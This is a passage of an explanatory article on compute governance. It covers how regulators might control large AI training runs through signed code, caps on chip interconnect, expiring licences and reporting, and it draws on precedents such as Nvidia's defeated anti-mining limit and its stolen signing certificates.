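# Controlling who can run large AI training jobs through signed code, chip tracking and cluster reporting, and what it would cost ordinary computing

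## Why computing power is a point of control

Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI development through the hardware it runs on. Governments or hardware makers would monitor or restrict the chips used to train AI models, instead of regulating only the models. Some measures already exist, such as the restrictions the United States has placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Others are recent law or still proposals, including requirements to report large installations, checks on where a chip is, chips that run only software with an approved signature, and chips that stop working when a permit expires. All of these measures depend on the most capable models needing an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, to train.

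### What a training run takes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the program that uses them. The process of setting these numbers is called a training run. The software takes text split into word fragments called tokens, predicts each token from those before it, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

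Training is mostly multiplication and addition, much of which can happen at once. AI accelerators are chips for this kind of parallel arithmetic, and the H100, from the American designer Nvidia, is the usual standard of comparison. A large training job needs many accelerators, so developers split the work, usually in two ways. They give each of many groups of chips an identical copy of the model and a different share of the text. At the end of every step, the groups pool their corrections so that all copies begin the next step with the same parameters. Developers also split each copy across several chips, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and those chips must exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Over ordinary network connections, chips would sit idle most of the time waiting for data, so developers put the accelerators close together and join them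 with very fast links. Accelerators that can work on one job in this way form a cluster.

Engineers measure a run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single step of arithmetic. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about 4 more operations. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the AI industry, counts only the active part. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a simple case. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained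 it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of a chip, and the share of that peak the chips achieve. In large runs the share is typically 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI, because chips lose time to memory and network delays. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, so at 40 per cent it sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

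A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that lawmakers have used as a threshold, would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the H100's launch price at $34,000, so the chips alone would cost about $1.1 billion. A nine-month run would still need more than 10,000 chips, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to run much longer than that.

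This cluster is modest by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used for the example run at the same efficiency, the run would take about two days. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

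### The case for acting on chips

The fullest statement of the case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. People's skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Chips are physical objects, and the authors claim three useful properties for them: large clusters can be detected, a chip's holder can stop others from using it, and computing power can be measured. They add that very few firms make the chips.

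A regulator would care about training in particular, even though most harm would come from use, because training is the last stage at which a model depends on a large number of chips. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen. Once a developer has published the parameters, or a thief has stolen them, copies can be anywhere.

Large computing sites are hard to hide from someone who is looking for them. On the server figures that Sastry and colleagues use, 32,000 H100s would draw about 41 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, roughly as much as tens of thousands of American households. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* introduces a public database of sites that Epoch AI follows through satellite images and permits. For many of these sites, Epoch AI can name the owner, the main user and the approximate capacity. This is good evidence that outsiders can find big commercial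 sites, but weaker evidence about secret ones, because the companies on the list had little reason to hide and nobody knows how many sites the list misses. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

Finding a data center also doesn't show what it is being used for. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The site could instead spend the month answering chatbot queries, and most AI compute does go to running finished models. A training run can also be spread across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

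The more important limit for policy is that the power to exclude others from a chip belongs to whoever holds it. The holder can unplug the chip, or keep it busy with one job so that it has no capacity left for another. A government that wants to exclude somebody has to keep chips out of that person's hands or put pressure on the cloud company that rents them out. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip once it has gone abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, enough for about twenty clusters like the one in the example. Controls inside the chip are meant to solve this problem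 by giving someone other than the holder a say in whether it works.

Developers can quantify a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran, using the arithmetic above, but outsiders mostly cannot. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It found 33 that it estimated had reached that level and another 22 that it thought were smaller but could not rule out. Where developers had published too little, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even its most confident estimates have a 90 per cent interval that runs from a third of the stated figure to three times it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed policy in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

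Even an exact count of computing power would be an imperfect guide to danger. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained it with less compute. CNAS raises a harder problem, which is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a given dangerous ability requires less and less hardware. A rule meant to keep that ability out of reach must therefore cover ever smaller clusters, which more people use for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues want small-scale and non-AI computing left out of any controls. That is easy if a rule applies only to the frontier, but much harder if it must restrict a fixed capability.

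### Few makers

The best-supported premise is that supply is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designed them. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon and which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ownership is also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at that time.

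A government that wanted a new feature in most future chips would have to persuade or compel only a handful of firms. Persuading or compelling Nvidia alone would not be enough, because Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain. Adding the feature to future chips would also leave out the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had already shipped by late 2025. The industry would also have to stay this concentrated while the feature was developed and deployed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop counters that meter a chip's work, and that wide deployment would take four more years.

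### How a digital signature works

Most of the on-chip proposals use the same cryptographic method. A signer generates a linked pair of numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the signing key secret but can share the public key with anyone, and a manufacturer can build the public key into a chip.

To sign a message, such as a program or a permit, the signer's computer first reduces it to a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the message changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the secret key to produce the signature. The recipient's computer recomputes the fingerprint from the message, applies the public key to the signature, and checks whether the results match.

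RSA, the algorithm that the US government failed to contain, can show this with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 4, the signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, the recipient raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4, which matches the fingerprint. If someone has altered the message so that its fingerprint is now 5, the check still gives 4 and fails. A forger would need the secret key, which can be found by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Anyone can factor 33, but no published method comes close to factoring the 600-digit numbers in real use.

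A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved the message and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the software is safe or that the approval was wise. A signature also does not expire by itself, so a permit that should lapse needs a limit written into it. In one design that Ansari describes, each permit is tied to a fresh random number from the chip, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. The factory stores the public key in memory that cannot be changed afterward, so the owner cannot substitute another key.

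A chip can also hold its own secret key and use it to sign statements about its identity and the software it is running, which is called remote attestation. Anyone who extracts that key can forge the statements. A chip that only checks signatures contains no such secret, so security depends on protecting the signing key, wherever its holder keeps it.

### Seeing, verifying and stopping

Proposals often combine these tools, although they serve different aims. A government may want to see who is training large models, verify what developers tell it, or be able to stop them. Ansari likewise sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

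| Control | How it works | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on clusters and training runs; know-your-customer rules | Owners and developers declare what they have and do; cloud companies establish who rents from them | See |
| Location verification | The delay before a chip's reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be | See where chips go; verify a declared location |
| Remote attestation and proofs of training | The chip or the developer supplies evidence of what ran | Verify |
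| Code signing | The chip refuses software without an approved signature | Stop; it also protects the software behind other controls |
| Offline licensing | The chip slows or halts when its permit runs out | Stop |
| Limits on fast links | Only a set number of chips can exchange data at full speed | Stop large runs while smaller jobs continue |

A tool that serves one aim may do nothing for another. If a company reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator learns that the run exists but needs attestation or an inspection to verify the figure, and neither of those would stop the run. A licence could stop it but would not show the regulator what the chips were computing. A licence also affects owners much more than a reporting duty does, because it gives an outsider continuing power over a machine that reporting would leave as the customer bought it.

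These controls also differ in how ready they are to use. Ansari rated them by reviewing published work, not by testing hardware. By those ratings, regulators could use cloud companies' billing records today, and know-your-customer rules need only ordinary engineering and coordination between providers. On-chip metering, which a licence for a fixed amount of computation would need, still requires research and has no working prototype.

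## Chips that run only signed code

Code signing is the on-chip control closest to everyday practice. Phones, game consoles, most new computers and Nvidia's data-centre chips check signatures when they start. Manufacturers use these checks to keep out tampered software and, on consoles, pirated games. A safety rule would use the same kind of check to restrict what a chip's owner can run. To be effective, the rule might have to extend well beyond firmware to the programs that customers write themselves.

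### Secure boot, step by step

Software can't reliably check itself, because someone who replaces the software can replace the check as well. Secure boot avoids this problem by starting from code that nobody can change after manufacture. The usual sequence is:

1. The manufacturer builds a small start-up program into the chip's read-only memory, along with a public key or the fingerprint of one.
2. When the power comes on, the chip runs this program before anything else. The program loads the first piece of firmware, computes its fingerprint and checks the signature. If the check fails, the chip goes no further.
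3. The accepted firmware loads the next layer of software and checks its signature in the same way.
4. Each later layer does the same for the one above it until the machine is ready for use.

Engineers call this a chain of trust and call its fixed beginning the root of trust. A flaw in one layer undermines every check above it. A flaw in the read-only program is the worst kind because the manufacturer can't fix it in chips it has already sold.

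After a manufacturer fixes a flaw in signed firmware, the old version still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it. To prevent this, many chips keep a counter that can only go up and reject firmware with a lower version number. This is called rollback protection, and any rule delivered as a software update depends on it.

### What Nvidia's data-centre chips check

On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the generations that began with the H100, the root of trust is a small security processor inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the startup sequence. The security processor starts from read-only memory as soon as the chip has power. The driver, the program the host computer uses to control the GPU, then sends the security processor the location of a piece of firmware, along with a fingerprint, a public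 key and a signature. The signature uses RSA, as in the small example earlier, but with numbers of about 925 digits. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and starts the GPU's main management firmware. Because the public key arrives with the firmware, the chip must also be able to confirm that the key is Nvidia's. Otherwise anyone could sign firmware with their own key and send the matching public key.

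Outsiders can see only part of the boot process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, took the boot order from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. It could not establish exactly how one internal processor passes control to the next, because that happens inside the chip.

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. But the host computer's operating system checks the signatures on drivers against certificates stored on the motherboard, and whoever administers the computer can usually change which certificates it accepts.

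Nvidia already decides which firmware its chips accept, but nobody checks the programs that customers run on them. Nvidia wanted existing code to run unchanged, even in the confidential-computing mode that hides a customer's work from the machine's owner. In that mode, a program starts only after the GPU has passed remote attestation, which assures the customer that the GPU is genuine but gives Nvidia no information about the program.

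### What a safety rule would add

Nvidia's chips already require signed firmware, so a government would need Nvidia to write the rule into that firmware but would not need a new signing system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing advanced AI as a national security problem, favours this approach because updating firmware does not require physically redesigning the chips. In one of its examples, a chip connects only to other chips on an approved list. It describes such measures as less than perfectly secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible controls, suggests firmware that blocks any training job spread over more than 16 GPUs, with rollback protection to stop users reinstalling older firmware.

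On chips already in use, the rule takes effect only if the owner installs the update. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that Nvidia usually bundles this firmware with new driver releases, which an owner can decline. Rollback protection only helps once the new firmware has run. A government could require new chips to ship with the rule, or make owners prove which firmware version their chips have.

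The driver could also enforce a rule. In one version, regulated GPUs would start only with a signed driver, which would stop the chip unless a regulator kept renewing permission to run it. The regulator would withhold permission from an owner who couldn't document where the chip had come from or who refused an inspection. The signature would only keep the owner from substituting a driver without the rule, and inspectors would find out what the chips were doing. The scheme is meant for companies that mostly obey the law, and it could leave the owner of 16 GPUs largely alone. A capable state that possessed the hardware could eventually defeat it.

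The GPU itself would have to check the driver, because an owner can reconfigure the operating system to skip the check. That would reverse Nvidia's move toward open drivers. Nvidia now publishes the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system's core, and its Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms require this open version. Anyone can read it, alter it and build a new copy. A signed-driver rule would stop owners of covered chips from running altered copies, unless the rule applied instead to the firmware, which Nvidia still signs.

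The most ambitious version applies to the individual jobs that customers run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that work only when a verifier has signed the particular job, and estimates that they would take two to five years to develop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor to guard each AI chip and enforce rules that can change over time, which might include allowing a model to run only with certain safeguards in place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a basic switch that turns the chip on or off, and leaves permits for specific models or approved workloads to future work.

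A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, applies the idea to finished open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and watch for misuse, but it can't do so when other people run the model on their own machines. The post proposes that GPUs refuse to load any model without a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The precedent is the web, where browsers check certificates issued by certificate authorities when they open a secure connection.

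The comparison with web certificates offers limited reassurance, because fraudulent websites can have valid certificates too. A certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the domain it asked for, and lets the two encrypt their traffic. The author accepts that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and suggests certifying instead that it is the original version its developer released. Copies retrained for harmful purposes would fail the check, but so would every harmless copy that a researcher or hobbyist had adapted. For that reason, the author would consider limiting the rule to very powerful models.

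But the chip would then have to recognise a powerful model that arrived without a certificate, and a GPU handles both AI models and weather simulations as large arrays of numbers. The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and has built a prototype with AMD's technology for protected virtual machines. The author treats the technical work as less of an obstacle than finding an authority that people would accept and giving Nvidia a reason to restrict its customers.

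### Approving code without knowing its effect

An authority signs a fixed file, but what the program does also depends on the data and settings it receives later. These have little effect on what firmware does, because firmware has a fixed job, but a very large effect on what AI software does.

An authority could, for example, examine and sign PyTorch, a free toolkit that researchers use to build and train neural networks. The same signed files could train a small model to find tumours in scans, or a language model that exceeds every compute threshold. The two training runs would differ in the description of the network, the training data and the number of chips, none of which the authority signed.

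Checking smaller pieces of code doesn't help. The GPU itself runs short programs called kernels. Kernels that multiply matrices do most of the arithmetic in training, and chemists and engineers use the same ones. An authority couldn't refuse to approve these kernels to prevent training without also making the chip useless for much of its ordinary work.

The signature could instead cover the code, settings and data together. The authority would then have a complete description of the job, but it would need to sign again after every change, and developers adjust settings and replace data in the middle of long runs. Much AI software also generates new kernels as it runs, to suit the dimensions of the model, so there is no finished file to sign in advance. Even with a complete description, the authority couldn't tell what the model will be able to do, because developers learn that by training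 and testing it.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. A chip therefore can't contain a universal test for dangerous programs, though examiners can still judge many individual ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would get around this by requiring programmers to supply a mathematical proof that each program for a powerful GPU meets a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program may and may not do. The GPU would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. They take the idea of proof-carrying code from George Necula's 1998 thesis, where the properties to be proved were much simpler, such as a program's correct handling of different types of data. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and they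 mention a general proof checker only 300 lines long. An AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof without anyone having to trust it, provided that it played no part in making the checker.

Requiring proof that code meets a safety specification would close the gap that a signature leaves, but the specification is hard to write. Nobody has a formal specification of a safe language model, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. They expect AI systems to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would generally run in place of the network, though the leading models of 2026 are still neural networks.

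In 2023 they also lacked AI systems that could write the necessary proofs automatically. That obstacle is now much smaller, because AI systems produce computer-checked proofs of difficult research mathematics. Better proof-writing doesn't supply the missing specification, though. The hardware also needs its own proof, because the other proofs are useless if an owner can tamper with the part of the chip that checks them.

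Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the effort of proving safety is unavoidable. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The logic is sound for proofs that exist in principle, but the shortest proof that a system is safe can be too long for anyone to find or check. Their argument is therefore a good reason to prefer proofs where people can get them, but a weaker reason to ban every program without one.

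### Approving every job, a few programs, or only the size

Without such proofs, an authority has to decide how much needs its approval. Requiring approval for every large job gives it the most control but also the most work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Programmers would also have to wait for a signature before running changed code.

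Approving a few general programs is far easier. The authority might sign the main training toolkits and some common scientific software, and let customers supply their own data and settings. It would learn almost nothing about any particular job this way, but it could enforce rules built into the approved software. For example, a signed toolkit could record the size of each training run, and the owner couldn't remove the recorder without invalidating the signature. But if a GPU accepts approved kernels in any order from any program on the host computer, an unapproved program can assemble them into a training run. To prevent this, the authority would have to control the host computer as well.

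A limit on job size can be enforced without knowing what the program does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the manufacturer groups chips into a fixed set, called a pod, and the chips can exchange data at full speed with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The second is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of the chips it communicates with, and refuses to connect to more than a maximum number of them. An authority can raise or lower that maximum with a signed message.

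At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a group capped at 16 chips would sustain about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. It would need almost 500 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and in 90 days it would complete about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of that amount. A limit on the total FLOP of each job would be weaker by itself, because training programs regularly save their progress, which would let an owner split a long run into a series of short jobs.

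A size limit would exempt most small users, and no official would have to read their code. It would still apply to large jobs unrelated to AI training, such as a climate simulation on thousands of GPUs, unless the authority made exceptions. It would also do little to control retrained open-weight models, a concern in the 2026 proposal, because adapting or running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

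O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an owner might evade the limit by splitting a training run between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A few compromised devices could carry the necessary data between them, without the owner breaking the protection on every chip. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the limit further. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the fast links and controlling who receives the keys. The H100 had dedicated encryption hardware only for its connection to the host computer. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs, in groups of up to eight, but a cap for frontier training would have to work across thousands.

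### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to a real trial of these ideas was Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. In 2020 and 2021, gamers couldn't find cards because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people whose computers performed vast numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The driver for the new RTX 3060 card would detect the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut its speed by about half, while games would run normally. Nvidia would sell separate processors to professional miners. According to the hardware news site TechPowerUp, a company spokesman said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a secure handshake to prevent removal of the limit.

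The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By the middle of March, Nvidia itself had released a driver for developers that lacked much of the card's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the mistake was permanent because Nvidia had signed the driver, it had no expiry date, and people had already copied it. The cards' signature check worked correctly when it accepted the driver, since the signature was Nvidia's own.

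In May 2021 Nvidia tried again, extending a revised limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelling the boxes, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards customers already owned kept their full speed. By August the mining software company NiceHash could reach 70 per cent of full mining speed, and in May 2022 it announced 100 per cent on nearly all restricted models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The revised limit had therefore held in part for about a year. The two exceptions had a third version of the limit, and NiceHash later recovered 90 per cent of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

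The limit probably did little for gamers. TechPowerUp judged that it had not eased the shortage, and attributed the later fall in card prices to the collapse of cryptocurrency values and to Ethereum's move away from this kind of mining on 15 September 2022. This is a journalist's assessment rather than a measurement, since nobody can observe what prices would have been without the limit. In October 2022 users found that new drivers no longer applied the restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*.

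Nvidia had an easier task than an AI regulator would have, because it needed to recognise one public algorithm that hardly changed, whereas AI developers constantly revise their training programs. But Nvidia had put its limit together quickly and was restricting cheap consumer products that it had sold by the million, while rules for AI would mostly concern expensive data-centre chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, does not cover gaming cards or whether people could use them to break such an agreement. A limit designed into the hardware from the start might last longer than Nvidia's did, but defeating it would also be worth much more than the roughly $5 a day that Smith estimated an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn.

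A more serious failure was the theft of two Nvidia code-signing certificates. On 23 February 2022 Nvidia learned that intruders had entered its network. A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and began publishing stolen files, which included the certificates. The group demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limit, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). Other criminals soon used the certificates to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's own.

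Windows still accepted both stolen Nvidia certificates for drivers, although one had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The certificates were for Windows software, which is separate from the firmware check inside a GPU, but the theft shows that a signing system can fail even when its mathematics is sound. If thieves stole the key used to enforce a safety rule, they could sign any code they liked, and chips with the matching public key fixed in permanent memory would keep accepting it.

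### Phones and game consoles

Phones are the most encouraging precedent. An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved through its signing system, and many skilled people have tried to remove that restriction, which is called jailbreaking. A commenter on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* says nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running a recent version of iOS. The commenter also cites an expert who thinks Nvidia's newer security features have been tested much less and probably contain flaws that specialists could find.

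Game consoles have a worse record, although their makers also design the hardware and have a strong financial reason to protect it. In 2010 hackers showed that a mistake in Sony's signing process let them work out secret keys for the PlayStation 3. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's main chip, which Nvidia had designed. Nintendo couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold and could fix the flaw only in new ones.

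AI chips would face more determined attackers than iPhones do. Most chip security protects a user from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the users may be the attackers. A company or government with thousands of identical chips could destroy some of them while looking for a weakness. It would also have good reason to keep a success secret, whereas people who jailbreak phones often publish their work for recognition. The absence of a known break would therefore be weaker evidence of security for AI chips than it is for iPhones.

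Phones also limit what unsigned code can do inside a signed program, but their method would not work for AI chips. The browser on an iPhone is signed, yet it runs scripts from any website the owner visits, without Apple's approval. The phone limits the damage by restricting what a script can access, such as the owner's files or camera, but it does not restrict the script's arithmetic. Training a model requires little except arithmetic, so this kind of restriction would not prevent it.

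## Licences that expire and built-in off-switches

Nvidia couldn't undo its mistake with the RTX 3060 partly because the driver it had signed had no expiry date. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a permit from an authority, such as a government agency, and slows down or stops when the permit runs out. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because the owner can deliver the permit by any route, even on a memory stick.

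### How the allowance runs down

James Petrie, who has worked on several of these designs, gives the algorithm in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The circuit that enforces the licence stores a number called the usage allowance.

1. When the power comes on, the allowance is zero and the chip can't do useful work.
2. The circuit generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the owner sends it to the authority.
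3. If the authority approves, it signs a permit for that nonce with its secret signing key and returns the permit.
4. The circuit checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of its wiring, and checks that the permit matches the nonce. If both checks succeed, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Every operation that the circuit lets through takes one off the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks further work until another permit arrives.

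The nonce that guards against reuse is 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If a million chips each contained 10,000 of these circuits, and every circuit received two permits a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10^13 permits. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would then be about 1 in 10^25. That holds only if the nonces are truly random. An attacker who could bias the generator might make it repeat an old nonce, so the design combines several sources of randomness.

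A remote "off" signal can fail because the authority may not know where a smuggled chip is, and the holder can keep the chip working by holding it offline behind metal shielding. A chip that needs a permit stops working unless the permit is renewed. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

The drawback is that a chip also stops when permits fail to arrive for an innocent reason, such as a broken connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests permits that last for days, to allow time for repairs, and satellite links or couriers for emergencies. But in this design a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off, so after a power cut the owner would need new permits for every chip.

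### How long a permit should last

Bill Foster, a physicist and Illinois Democrat in the US Congress, advocates time-limited licences. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) argued that a location check can reveal a missing chip but can't stop anyone from using it. He gave the example of a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty when the inspectors returned soon afterward. If the chips had needed licences, the authority could have refused to renew those licences. Foster also wants licences to support reporting duties, because an owner who stopped filing reports would have to account for the lapse at the next renewal.

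Foster suggested renewing licences every six months, with the chip checking its licence against a trusted internal clock each time it starts. This would require secure boot that nobody can bypass, and Foster found Nvidia's public documents unclear about whether a debugging mode bypasses it. The bill Foster had just introduced would require chips to be able to prove their location, but would only order a study of licensing. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies that version as the Chip Security Act.

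The 32,000-chip cluster described earlier could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a thief who took the chips just after a six-month permit was renewed could complete two runs before it expired. A one-week permit would cover about 8 per cent of one run. The chip would also have to repeat the check while it was working, or an owner could avoid renewal by never restarting it. Shorter permits give better control over stolen chips, but they require honest owners to renew more often, and any renewal can fail.

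### What the permit measures

A 2024 report on on-chip controls by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, laid much of the groundwork for expiring licences. It looked for features that might justify exempting some chips from export restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe three parts to the scheme: the licence, a meter that records use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. Ansari reports that RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its performance. At that speed, the 90-day training run would take about 25 years. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, under which customers bought licences to unlock extra functions in their processors.

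The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moving to and from memory. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. All AI chips can count these cycles, and the count closely tracks how long a chip has been in use. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week at the speed of an H100. It would run down equally fast whether the chip was simulating a protein or training a language model.

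Counting FLOP would match the legal thresholds better, but one chip's count is a poor guide to the size of a job. Each chip in the example cluster performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days, and a chip running a laboratory's small jobs for the same period could reach the same total. To limit the size of training runs, the meter would need information about which chips were working together.

A licence that expires on a date needs a secure clock that keeps running while the chip is off. A licence for a fixed amount of work doesn't, but an owner could leave chips idle and save up licences to use after regulators stop issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they send more.

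### Reusing the counters on existing chips

The cheapest design uses counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100 can record its FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. New firmware could stop the chip when one of these counts reaches the limit in a signed licence. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The task looked easier than building Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining because the firmware wouldn't have to recognise what the chip was computing.

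Existing chips may have little secure memory for recording used licences. Petrie proposes storing the record in fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and thinks a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a new licence every week, they would run out in less than two years. To avoid this, the authority could issue licences that last longer, or the chip could request a new permit with a nonce each time it started.

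The counters are a weak point. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers this design the weakest of the three against a determined attacker because firmware interfaces give access to the counters. A single flaw in the licensing firmware could also unlock every chip that runs it. If Nvidia fixed the flaw, an owner who wanted to exploit it could decline the update, unless the old firmware stopped receiving licences.

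Petrie accepts that the design is vulnerable to physical attack but expects such attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Ansari thinks adapted counters could be useful in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, but in April 2026 still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research.

### Thousands of small switches

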